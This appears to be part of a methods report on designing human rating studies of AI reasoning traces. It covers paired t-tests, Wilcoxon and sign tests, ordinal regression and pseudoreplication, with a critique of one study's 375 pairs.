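Scores and direct choices can also differ. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. They converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 and a 4 counted as a preference for the first answer. These preferences differed from the direct choices for 59% of the pairs. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods produced opposite preferences for 14% of all pairs.

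Much of what Bansal and colleagues treat as a serious inconsistency between the methods could be ordinary disagreement between people, because different people did the two tasks, and people also disagree when they do the same task. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to their table of scores against choices gives 63.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because both sides of that table combine several people's judgements, which should raise agreement.

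For clarity ratings, it makes sense to collect separate scores first and a graded preference afterwards. The scores show how clear each trace is, and the preference can separate traces that got the same score.

### Graded preferences for explanations of an agent's actions

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used graded preferences to compare explanations of what two software agents do in a simulated disaster. The agents, a medic and an engineer, move through a grid of 20 rooms to clear rubble and rescue victims. Each explanation gives a reason for one move, such as the engineer heading for a room with rubble. An outside model or a person writes the explanation after watching the agent, so it isn't a reasoning trace, but a study of traces could use the same rating method.

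The researchers compared four kinds of explanation. Path, their own method, approximates the agent's behavior with a decision tree, takes the branch that leads to the move, and has a language model put that branch into words. State gives the language model examples of the agent's behavior instead of the branch. Template lists the conditions on the branch in stock sentences. A human expert wrote the fourth kind.

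Twenty-nine participants, mostly university students, watched animations of the agents and read two explanations at a time, labelled A and B in random order. They marked any false information or illogical reasoning, then indicated on a five-point scale which explanation better helped them understand the agent's move.

| Comparison | n | r | p | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path and Template | 81 | +0.709 | < 0.001 | Path |
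| Path and State | 81 | +0.061 | 0.28 | neither clearly |
| Path and human expert | 74 | −0.405 | < 0.001 | human expert |

n is the number of comparisons, so some participants must have contributed several. The effect size r is positive if people preferred Path and close to 0 if they had no overall preference. It matches z/√n, where z is the standardized result of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the next section explains. The researchers had predicted that Path would beat State and do as well as the human expert, but neither prediction held.

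The tie between Path and State is the most revealing result, because the preference ratings did not reflect a large difference in usefulness. The participants also predicted an agent's next move, and they were right far more often with Path explanations than with State explanations. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high going by the labels in the main text, or 18 times as high going by those in the appendix.

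Interviews suggest one reason is that some participants gave a State explanation credit because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy. They preferred it or rated it as equal even though they knew it did not fit the strategy of the agent they were shown. Readers of reasoning traces might be just as generous. For example, they might accept an LDL formula that divides by 6 because they assume some other formula does.

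Asking participants to mark errors didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between whether participants marked an explanation as containing false information and whether it did (p = 0.61). Asking separately whether the explanation fits what the agent did might reveal mismatches that people notice and forgive, but not those they miss.

### Order, carry-over and hidden sources

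A rater has to make sense of the patient note while reading the first trace, but already knows the case when reading the second. If traces from one source always come first, they may get lower scores for ease of following even if they are just as clear.

One trace can also affect another's score by explaining something the other leaves out, which is known as a carry-over effect. A rater who has just read a trace that states the formula will understand "215 − 10 − 77 = 128", which is cryptic on its own. This problem is specific to strict pairs, since a trace about a different patient and a different formula would help less.

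The standard remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, which means showing the sources to different raters in different orders. For four sources, four orders are enough: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each source appears once in every position and comes directly after each other source once. Raters can be divided equally among these orders only if their number is a multiple of four, such as sixteen.

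Counterbalancing evens out the effect of position, but not carry-over that is stronger in one order than the other. Raters find a terse trace much clearer after reading a full one, but find a full trace only a little clearer after reading a terse one, so counterbalanced studies underestimate the average gap between the two. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first trace that each rater saw for each problem. This loses most of the advantage of pairing, but a very different result would be a warning sign of uneven carry-over.

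Position may matter little when readers see both texts at once. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side. The answer in the first position won 49.94% of the time. This result doesn't cover traces that raters read one after another.

Compar:IA reveals the models' names only after the vote. Raters who see a name may score the model's reputation, so a study of traces should use neutral labels. It should also reassign the labels for each problem, because a rater who disliked "Model B" twice may expect to dislike it again. Some people will still recognize a model by its style. Researchers can ask raters at the end to guess the sources, and if the guesses are much better than chance, the labels weren't enough to conceal the models' identities.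 Pal and colleagues asked participants to rank "the following models'" explanations but don't report whether the models' names were visible or in what order the traces appeared.

### Length and formatting

Zilinskas and colleagues also measured how presentation relates to winning. After controlling for other features of the text and which models wrote the answers, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that means a win rate of roughly 53% instead of 50%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, and greater length with 8%.

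These effects are small for a single vote but can change a ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of a model in Pal and colleagues' study, fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking did not agree better with outside measures of ability. Longer answers may be more complete, in which case adjusting for length removes credit for real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings.

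Not every dataset shows a length effect. In Bansal and colleagues' dataset, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, but all the answers were short. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were consistently but only slightly longer. Traces vary in length far more than chatbot answers do, and among the longest traces readers could well prefer the shorter ones, since readers of the long DeepSeek R1 traces found them exhausting.

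A better test is to change the length while keeping the underlying reasoning the same. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) started from the proofs of a logic program that detects events such as illegal fishing. They applied up to three rules, each removing one type of information, then had 123 crowdworkers and five industry experts judge the resulting explanations. People generally preferred fuller explanations that left out the low-level steps of formal logic. The experts did not need the background knowledge. So length mattered mainly because of what the extra text contained, and which content was useful depended on the reader.

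Researchers can at least remove bold text, headings and lists from traces, or format all traces alike. They can also report the average trace length for each source. Adjusting the ratings for length is riskier. A short trace may be unclear because it leaves out steps, and researchers would then be correcting for the cause of the low rating as if it were a bias. If possible, they should include some pairs of similar length and check whether the preference remains in those pairs.

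### The answers in competing traces

When two traces give different answers, raters who see both will know that at least one is wrong. They may then rate the reasoning behind the answer they believe as clearer. This could often have happened in Pal and colleagues' study if the raters read full traces, because the two single models each got most of the main benchmark problems wrong.

Researchers can choose problems on which all sources reach the same answer, though these tend to be easier. Alternatively, they can analyze pairs with matching and conflicting answers separately. If a source is rated higher only when the answers conflict, the ratings may reflect its answers rather than the clarity of its reasoning.

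Hiding the answers also has risks, because it can remove part of the reasoning. For their main experiments, Pal and colleagues deleted every sentence that stated the answer. Doing this to the orderly LDL trace would remove "Therefore LDL = 215 − 10 − 77 = 142 mg/dL," which contains the trace's only error. The remaining text would have no errors, but it would also lack the subtraction. If a model made these deletions in traces from several sources, it would probably damage some more than others, depending on whether they put the answer in a separate sentence.

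Asking for the clarity ratings in two stages is safer. Raters first score the working with the answer masked but the calculation intact ("215 − 10 − 77 = …"), then see the answer and judge whether it follows. Every trace should get the same treatment.

### The raters and their attention

The study by Blom and colleagues suggests that experts and lay readers may want different traces, so an average over a mixed group may not describe what either wants. Pairing cancels out a programmer's habit of giving medical traces low scores, but it doesn't help if programmers dislike traces that skip the formula more than other readers do. Researchers should recruit the kind of reader the traces are for, or record each rater's expertise and report the groups separately.

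Inattentive raters usually pull the result towards zero. Someone who gives every trace a 3 contributes differences of zero, and someone who clicks at random contributes noise that averages zero. If 3 raters out of 15 do either, a true gap of 1 point shrinks to an expected 0.8.

Researchers can check attention by showing raters a trace whose last line contradicts its working and asking whether the two match. They can also show the same trace twice under different labels. Attentive raters should express no strong preference between the copies, and the spread of their scores shows how much of the difference between two distinct traces could be noise. Researchers should decide whom to exclude before they look at the ratings, because dropping people whose preferences seem odd can create a consensus that wasn't there.

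## The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on rating data

Ten raters each score two traces for the same problem on clarity of steps, one from source A and one from source B. Subtracting each rater's score for B from their score for A gives ten differences:

+1, +1, 0, +2, −1, +1, 0, +1, +2, −1

Six raters scored A higher, two scored B higher and two scored them the same. On average, A scored 0.6 points higher. But another ten raters would have given somewhat different scores, and a lead this large could arise by chance even if raters in general found the two sources equally clear.

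The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test both produce a p-value, which is how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis here is roughly that the sources don't differ. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A p-value of 0.11 means that if the sources were equally clear, about 11 studies in 100 would give a result at least this extreme, in one direction or the other. It doesn't mean that there is an 11% probability that the sources are equally clear.

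### The t-test by hand

The t-test compares the average difference with the amount by which such averages tend to vary from one sample to the next. The ten differences add up to 6, so their average is 0.6. Their squared distances from 0.6 add up to 10.4. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.075. The rest is two divisions:

standard error = 1.075 / √10 = 0.34

t = 0.6 / 0.34 = 1.77

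The average is 1.77 standard errors above zero. The researcher finds the p-value for this number from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of differences. The t distribution is a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, which allow for the standard deviation being an estimate. The two-sided p-value is about 0.11, so the result isn't significant.

That is weak evidence against A's lead, because ten raters are too few to detect a lead of this size reliably. If the true average and spread matched those in the sample, a study would need about 28 raters for an 80% chance of a significant result.

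The null hypothesis of the t-test is that the average difference is zero among all the raters the study might have recruited. The p-value is exact if the differences are independent and normally distributed. Differences between five-point scores can't be normal, since they are whole numbers from −4 to +4. The test can still be justified with many independent differences, because their average is approximately normal even when the differences aren't, but it is doubtful that ten are enough.

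### The signed-rank test by hand

The signed-rank test replaces the differences with ranks. The researcher drops the two zeros and ranks the other eight differences by size, ignoring their signs. Six have size 1 and would take ranks 1 to 6, so each gets the average of those ranks, 3.5. The other two have size 2, so they share ranks 7 and 8 and get 7.5 each.

| Size of difference | Average rank | Rank sum where A scored higher | Rank sum where B scored higher |
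|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 × 3.5 = 14 | 2 × 3.5 = 7 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 × 7.5 = 15 | 0 |
| Total | | W+ = 29 | W− = 7 |

If the sources don't differ, each of the eight differences was as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others, so all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs were equally likely. The p-value is the share of those combinations whose rank sums are at least as lopsided as 29 to 7.

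W− is 7 or less in 22 of the 256 patterns: 1 with no negative differences, 6 with one negative difference of size 1, and 15 with two negative differences of size 1. A single negative difference of size 2 brings W− to 7.5. Another 22 patterns favor B just as strongly, so the exact p-value is 44/256, or 0.17.

Statistical software often uses a normal approximation instead of counting. For these data, the approximation with the usual corrections gives 0.12. A course page from the University of Minnesota therefore warns students not to use wilcox.test, the statistics language R's standard function, on data with ties or zeros, and rating data nearly always have both.

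The same counting method works for the average. Of the 256 sign patterns, 48 give an average at least 0.6 from zero, so the p-value is 0.19. The t-test's p-value of 0.11 is therefore rather lower than the coin-toss argument alone supports.

The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, which is a stronger condition than an average of zero. Suppose source A leaves out a formula. Of 80 raters, 64 know the formula, like the brevity and score A one point higher than source B, while the other 16 can't follow A and score it four points lower. The average difference is zero, so t is zero too. But the signed-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.02 in favor of A, because ranking reduces the weight of the large differences relative to the small ones. This significant result shows that the differences aren't symmetric around zero, but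 it doesn't mean that A is clearer on average.

### Why the signed-rank test is not purely ordinal

Researchers often choose the signed-rank test because ratings are ordinal, meaning that the scores have an order but not necessarily equal steps between them. The test avoids averaging the scores, but it ranks the differences between paired scores by size, so the researcher has to assume that going from 2 to 4 is a bigger change than going from 4 to 5.

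That assumption can determine which source rates higher. Suppose ten raters all give source A a 4, while five of them give source B a 5 and the other five give it a 2. The differences (A minus B) are −1 five times and +2 five times. A has the higher average (4 against 3.5), and the differences in its favor have the higher rank sum (40 against 15).

Now suppose these raters reserve the 5 for exceptional traces, so the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large as each of the other steps. We can represent this by scoring a 5 as 7. The order of the scores hasn't changed, but the differences are now −3 and +2. B now has the higher average (4.5 against 4), and the rank sums have swapped to 40 for B and 15 for A.

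The sign test avoids the problem by using only the direction of each difference. In this example the raters split five to five, however large the steps are. The test's null hypothesis is that a rater who scores the sources differently is as likely to favor one as the other. In the original ten-rater example, six favored A and two favored B. A split at least that uneven occurs in 74 of the 256 possible sequences of eight coin tosses, so p = 0.29.

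The sign test gives a larger p-value because it ignores the sizes of the differences, but this also means that a few odd ratings have little effect on it. The University of Minnesota page compares the methods by their breakdown point, the share of wildly wrong values that an estimate can tolerate before it becomes useless. The breakdown point is zero for the average, about 0.29 for the estimate that goes with the signed-rank test and 0.5 for the one that goes with the sign test. This advantage matters less for ratings than for, say, incomes, because no difference on a five-point scale can exceed 4.

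### Zeros and ties

Two of the ten raters gave the same rating twice, and on a five-point scale the share of ties can easily be much higher. If half of all ratings are 4s and half are 5s, even two unrelated ratings will match half the time.

Because the signed-rank test drops zeros, it ignores how many raters saw no difference. Adding twenty raters who scored A and B equally would leave its p-value at exactly 0.17. The t-test's p-value would also stay at about 0.11, even though the average lead would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 points. The University of Minnesota page says that ignoring data that favor the null hypothesis "still seems like cheating," though it accepts dropping zeros for the signed-rank test.

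Dropping zeros also limits how small the p-value can get. Suppose that 5 of 15 raters score A one point higher and the other 10 give equal scores. Only five differences remain, and with 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The result can't be significant at the 0.05 level, even though everyone with a preference prefers A. A t-test on the same data gives 0.02, and the normal approximation to the signed-rank test gives 0.04. A researcher using either of these standard procedures could report a significant result that the exact test doesn't support.

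In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros along with the other differences and removing them only afterwards. In the ten-rater example, the zeros take ranks 1 and 2, so the differences of size 1 get an average rank of 5.5 and those of size 2 get 9.5. W+ is then 41 and W− is 11. As the number of zeros grows, the ratios between the remaining ranks move closer to 1, and the test becomes more like the sign test.

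| Test on the ten differences | p |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.11 |
| Signed-rank test, normal approximation | 0.12 |
| Signed-rank test, exact | 0.17 |
| Signed-rank test with Pratt's zeros, exact | 0.19 |
| Average difference, by counting sign patterns | 0.19 |
| Sign test | 0.29 |

None of these is significant, but with a slightly larger lead, the choice of test could determine whether the result is significant. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the ratings and state how it handles zero differences, since software packages differ. JMP uses Pratt's method, while R's wilcox.test drops the zeros.

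In *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, Derrick and White compared tests on simulated paired ratings on a five-point scale. They drew pairs of normally distributed judgements, converted each judgement to one of five scores and ran each test 10,000 times per setting. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.75 and no difference between the sources, a test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of runs. The signed-rank test did so in 2.4%, the paired t-test in 4.4% and Pratt's version of the signed-rank test in 5.5%. When one source was better by one point at the median, the three tests detected the difference in 30%, 40% and 42% of runs respectively. With thirty pairs, all three detected it in about 90% of runs.

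So dropping zeros mainly reduces power in small studies. Ignoring the pairing reduces it far more. An independent t-test, the kind used in Pal and colleagues' main text, detected the difference in only 8% of runs on the same ten pairs.

### May researchers average ordinal ratings?

The objection to using t-tests on ratings has three premises:

1. The scores have an order, but the steps between them may be unequal.
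2. Averages of such scores support conclusions only if the steps are equal.
3. The t-test compares averages.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the third is true by definition. The argument is about the second.

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, rejects three common complaints about t-tests and related methods: that the sample is too small, that the data aren't normal and that the ratings are ordinal. He argues that studies going back to the 1930s show that these methods give sound results even when their assumptions fail. But *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* cites more recent work suggesting that the early studies underestimated how badly real data violate the assumptions.

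de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, tested the t-test on ratings directly. They defined 14 distributions of five-point scores, from one in which 90% of raters choose 5 to one split almost entirely between 1s and 5s. For each combination they drew 10,000 pairs of samples and compared the t-test with the Mann–Whitney test, the rank test for separate groups. Neither test's false-alarm rate was ever more than 3 percentage points above the intended 5%. Their ability to detect differences was similar for most combinations, with some striking exceptions. In one comparison with 200 ratings per sample, the t-test missed the difference 71% of the time and the Mann–Whitney test only 9%. The two averages were close (3.70 and 3.54), but the first distribution had far more 5s.

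*A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* also found that, in a real survey, the two kinds of test led to the same conclusions in practically all cases.

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert ratings. Every article that analyzed ordinal data treated the scores as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversals, in which the group that is truly lower comes out higher. They also found that averaging several items doesn't reduce these problems.

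The two sides' results are compatible because they concern different claims. One claim is that source A gets higher average scores than source B. Testing it with a t-test requires independent observations and an average whose sampling distribution is roughly normal, but not equal steps between rating points. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) points out that the assumptions of statistical tests rarely involve levels of measurement. The other claim is that raters find A clearer than B. Because scores record clarity imperfectly, this claim also requires a link between average scores and raters' underlying judgements.

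De Winter and Dodou's false-alarm results concern the first claim. They drew both samples from the same distribution, and two identical distributions remain identical whatever the size of the steps, so their simulation could not have produced a reversal. Derrick and White started from underlying judgements but gave both sources the same spread. Under that condition, the source with the higher underlying average always has the higher average score too, so their simulation could not have produced a reversal either.

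### A reversal with equal steps

Reversals can occur even when the steps are equal, if one source divides raters more than the other and many judgements are near the end of the scale. Suppose that each rater judges clarity on a continuous scale, then reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Any judgement above 4.5 becomes a 5, however far above it is. Judgements are normally distributed, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for source A, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for source B.

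| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 2% | 48% | 50% | 4.48 | 4.5 |
| B | 4% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 60% | 4.23 | 5.0 |

Raters judge B to be clearer on average but give it a lower average score, because the scale cuts off B's most enthusiastic judgements and leaves most of the critical ones intact. With 200 separate ratings of each source, the expected gap in average scores is 2.8 standard errors, so a t-test would usually find A significantly better. Rank tests don't show that B is clearer either, because a random rating of A is higher than a random rating of B 31% of the time and lower 30% of the time.

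To check whether the size of the steps between scores might matter, a researcher can compare the share of each source's ratings at or above each score. If A's share is at least as high as B's every time, no choice of steps can give B the higher average. Here, A has more ratings of 4 or above (98% against 77%), but B has more 5s. When the shares cross like this, the averages alone can't show which source is better, although a different choice of steps won't necessarily reverse their order.

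### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression estimates the underlying judgements instead of treating the scores as measurements. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) recommend it for psychology and explain the most common version, the cumulative model. It works like the reversal example. Each rater has a continuous judgement, and thresholds divide the continuum into scores. If source s has an average judgement μ and standard deviation σ, and τ₁ to τ₄ are the thresholds, the probability of a score k is

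P(score = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The second term is 0 for the lowest score, and the first term is 1 for the highest. In the example, the probability that source B gets a 4 is Φ(−0.25) − Φ(−0.75) = 0.40 − 0.23 = 0.17, as in the table.

In practice, the researcher starts with the percentages, and software finds the thresholds, averages and spreads that fit them best. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre's example uses 829 answers to a survey question about government funding for stem-cell research, with four options from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". The estimated thresholds were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57, so "probably fund" covered about twice as much of the continuum as "probably not fund". People with liberal religious beliefs were 0.31 standard deviations more favorable to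 funding than moderates, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.50.

For paired ratings, the researcher adds a term for each rater's generosity, which keeps the benefit of pairing. The standard model assumes the same spread in every group, so a researcher who applied it to the reversal example would probably miss B's lead. Bürkner and Vuorre show how to let the spread vary between groups. With that version and enough ratings, the researcher would find that B's average is higher and its judgements are four times as spread out.

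This flexibility depends on assumptions that five scores can't fully test. The model uses the shape of the ratings below 4.5 to estimate how far B's judgements extend above it, and that estimate would change if the judgements weren't normally distributed. Ten or fifteen raters also provide little data for estimating four thresholds, two averages and two spreads.

The underlying average may not be the right thing to compare, either. *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a blog post about Liddell and Kruschke's article, presents star ratings of two films for which a t-test and an ordinal model give strongly opposite results. A reader objected that they would buy the film the model ranked lower, which had fewer one-star ratings and more four-star ratings than the other. The post's author agreed that the underlying average shouldn't be the only guide, since the spread shows how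 consistently viewers reacted, and added that the viewers had chosen which films to rate.

The same choice arises with traces. In the reversal example, 23% of raters give source B a 3 or lower, compared with 2% for source A. A hospital that needs every doctor to follow the reasoning should choose A, whatever the underlying averages are. For most rating studies, a reasonable approach is to use a paired t-test, publish the share of raters choosing each score, and fit an ordinal model if the shares cross or the spreads differ a lot.

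### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. In Pal and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.15 points lower than the QwQ+OSS/DAPO ensemble on the Confidence item, but the difference was still significant in the signed-rank test (p < 0.05) because the analysis counted 375 pairs. If a t-test gave a similar p-value, the gap would be only 0.10 to 0.13 times the standard deviation of the differences. The next section examines whether 375 was the right number.

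The mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences is a standardized mean difference. In the ten-rater example it is 0.6/1.075 = 0.56. Researchers can also divide by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, which may give a very different result. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.875, an average gap of half a point is 1.0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second, because strong correlation makes the differences less variable. A paper should specify which method it uses. For a single five-point item, the gap in scale points is often easier to interpret than either.

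The rank-biserial correlation goes with the signed-rank test. It is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total:

(W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−) = (29 − 7) / 36 = 0.61

It runs from −1, if every nonzero difference favors B, to +1, if every one favors A. Because it ignores zeros, it would still be 0.61 if another hundred raters rated A and B equally. It is also a different measure from the r that Zhang and colleagues reported for explanations of an agent's moves. Reporting the plain counts (six for A, two for B, two equal) avoids both problems.

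A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured the difference. For the t-test, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.17 to 1.37 points. If the test's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true average in 95% of studies. The ten ratings are compatible with no difference, but also with a lead of more than a point, which calling the result "not significant" would hide.

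The signed-rank test has its own confidence interval. The researcher averages every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, which gives 55 values here. Their median, 0.5, is the estimated lead. The ninth-smallest and ninth-largest values give a 95% interval from 0 to 1.5. According to the University of Minnesota page, ties and zeros should make no difference to this procedure, although R's built-in functions change their calculation when the data contain either.

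Pal and colleagues report average differences and significance levels, but no standardized effect sizes or confidence intervals. Intervals would have been especially useful for the difference in clarity of steps between the two leading sources, where their tests gave conflicting results.

### The Friedman test for rankings

When raters rank several traces, the Friedman test checks whether some sources tend to rank higher than others. Its null hypothesis is that every order is equally likely. Suppose that five raters rank four traces from 1 (most understandable) to 4:

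| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 7 | 9 | 16 | 18 |

Without any real differences, each rank sum should be near 12.5. The test measures how far they stray from that. With N raters, k traces and rank sums R, the statistic is

Q = 12 / (N·k·(k + 1)) · ΣR² − 3·N·(k + 1)

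Here ΣR² is 49 + 81 + 256 + 324 = 710, so Q = 0.12 × 710 − 75 = 10.2. Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, though the approximation is rough for five raters. A significant result shows that at least one source tends to rank differently from another. To find out which sources differ, the researcher has to compare them two at a time and correct for making several comparisons.

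The Friedman test is closer to the sign test than to the signed-rank test, even though it uses ranks. With only two traces, each rater's ranking shows only which trace they preferred, which is the same information the sign test uses. The version above requires every rater to rank every trace.

The Friedman test would have suited Pal and colleagues' Best Overall item, but they ran pairwise tests without it, including signed-rank tests on the differences between ranks. Those differences depend partly on where raters place the other traces. A rater who ranks the traces A, B, C, D puts A one place above B, while a rater who ranks them A, C, D, B puts A three places above B. The second rater may still find A only slightly clearer than B, with C and D falling between them. A sign test on which of two traces each rater placed higher is therefore safer for rankings, because adding or removing a third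 trace doesn't change its result unless raters also change their minds about the first two.

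## How many independent observations a rating study has

The paired t-test and the signed-rank test both assume that the differences are independent of one another. This was reasonable for the ten differences in the preceding section, which came from ten different raters. Suppose each difference is listed five times, which gives 50 values but adds no raters. The average is still 0.6 points, but both tests now give highly significant results. The t statistic rises from 1.77 to 4.1 and its p-value falls from 0.11 to below 0.001, while the signed-rank test's approximate p-value falls from 0.12 to 0.0003.

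A real study would produce data identical to the copied list if the ten raters each judged five problems and each rater's preference was the same every time. The 40 extra differences would show that these ten people are consistent, but not whether an eleventh person would agree with them. Real raters are less consistent, so further ratings from the same person do add information, though usually less than ratings from a new person would.

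The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one independent observation. For the copied list, the right unit is the rater, and there are ten raters. Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as independent, which makes p-values too small.

### Where 375 pairs could have come from

Fifteen raters with five examples each could have given at most 75 ratings of each source, and so at most 75 strict pairs for any two sources. But Pal and colleagues report 375 pairs for every comparison in their appendix table of paired tests.

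The number 375 is 15 × 5 × 5. An analysis would produce that many pairs if it matched each rater's ratings of one source with all of that rater's ratings of the other, even when the ratings were for different problems. This can happen by accident when software joins two tables of ratings by rater but not by problem. The paper doesn't explain how the pairs were formed, so this explanation is an inference from the arithmetic.

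Suppose a rater gives source A a 5 and a 4 on two problems, and gives source B a 3 and a 4. Pairing the ratings by problem gives differences of +2 and 0. Crossing compares every A rating with every B rating, which gives four differences: +2, +1, +1 and 0. The average is 1 either way, but the number of observations has doubled. The four differences are not independent, because any one of them follows from the other three. With five problems, crossing turns ten ratings into 25 differences, and nine of these determine the other 16.

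If this happened, the average differences in the table are still correct and only the significance levels are wrong. Crossing also undoes the pairing by problem, since most of the 25 differences compare traces for different patients.

### Two analyses of the same ratings

The paper's two analyses disagree about the two leading sources, DAPO-Qwen-32B and the QwQ+DAPO/OSS ensemble.

| | Main text | Appendix table |
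|---|---|---|
| Test | independent t-test | signed-rank test |
| Correction for multiple tests | Bonferroni | none mentioned |
| Clarity of Steps | no significant difference | ensemble higher by 0.41, p < 0.001 |
| Ease of Following | no significant difference | ensemble higher by 0.41, p < 0.001 |
| Confidence | no significant difference | ensemble higher by 0.31, p < 0.001 |

A rough calculation suggests that the number of observations alone could account for the disagreement. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 75 for each source, a gap of 0.41 is 2.5 standard errors from zero in an independent t-test. The p-value is about 0.013, which would be significant for a single test but not after a correction for six tests. With 375 pairs of unrelated ratings, the same gap is more than 5 standard errors from zero, because multiplying the number of observations by five multiplies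 t by √5, or about 2.2.

The independent t-test isn't right either. It treats a rater's five ratings of a source as independent, which makes the p-value too small, but it also doesn't cancel out differences in generosity between raters, which makes the p-value too large. We can't tell which error is bigger without the individual ratings.

The difference between the two analyses affects what we can conclude about ensembles from the study. Pal and colleagues write on their project page that ensemble methods "received the best ratings across all evaluation criteria." One of the two ensembles did have the highest averages, but the other came third of four. The two analyses differ on the top ensemble's lead over DAPO-Qwen-32B, a single model.

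### The design effect

A standard formula shows how much dependent observations are worth. Suppose each rater contributes m differences, and any two differences from the same rater have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the overall average is then larger than it would be with independent differences, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. For the copied list, m is 5 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 5 and the 50 differences have an effective sample size of 10. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of observations.

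For the 375 pairs, m is 25. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, which gives an effective sample size of about 46. The paper doesn't report the correlation, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But if the analysis did cross the ratings, the correlation can't be close to zero, because each of a rater's 25 differences shares a rating with eight of the others. Even if raters have no lasting preferences, this makes the average correlation about 1/6 and the effective sample size 75. The correlation reaches 0.3 if lasting preferences account for just 16% of the variance in the differences. If each rater's preference never varied, the effective sample size would be 15.

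The next table applies the middle figure to the gaps in clarity of steps, using an assumed standard deviation of 1.4 for the differences. This is about what two unrelated ratings would give if each had a standard deviation of 1.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard errors from zero, 375 pairs | Standard errors from zero, 46 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ+DAPO/OSS over GPT-OSS-20B | 1.58 | 21.9 | 7.7 |
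| DAPO-Qwen-32B over GPT-OSS-20B | 1.16 | 16.0 | 5.6 |
| QwQ+DAPO/OSS over DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.41 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| QwQ+OSS/DAPO over GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

With 15 raters, a gap must be about 2.1 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 0.05 level. So the top two sources probably got higher ratings than the other two, at least on these problems, but the order within each pair is uncertain.

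This weakens the argument that readers prefer the traces that bring other models into agreement. If the ratings show only which two sources lead, an unrelated measure has a 1 in 6 chance of matching that pair, compared with a 1 in 24 chance of matching the full ranking.

### Averaging each rater's ratings

The simplest remedy is to reduce each rater's scores to a single number, the difference between the rater's average score for source A and average score for source B. Fifteen raters then give 15 differences, and either test from the preceding section applies. This works best if every rater judged the same number of problems. Averages can also take more values than whole-number scores, so the differences include fewer zeros and ties, which complicate the signed-rank test.

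To measure what can happen without this step, Steen and Markert fitted a statistical model to real ratings of summaries, then used it to simulate studies in which all the summarization systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A test at the 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of these studies. When the same three people made all the judgements, ordinary tests found a false difference in about 40% of studies. With 60 people, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

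Many studies use only a few raters. One survey of 95 human evaluations found that 25 used five raters or fewer, 12 used more, and 58 didn't report a number. Researchers who tested for significance mostly used t-tests or analysis of variance, the equivalent for several groups. Both tests assume that observations are independent.

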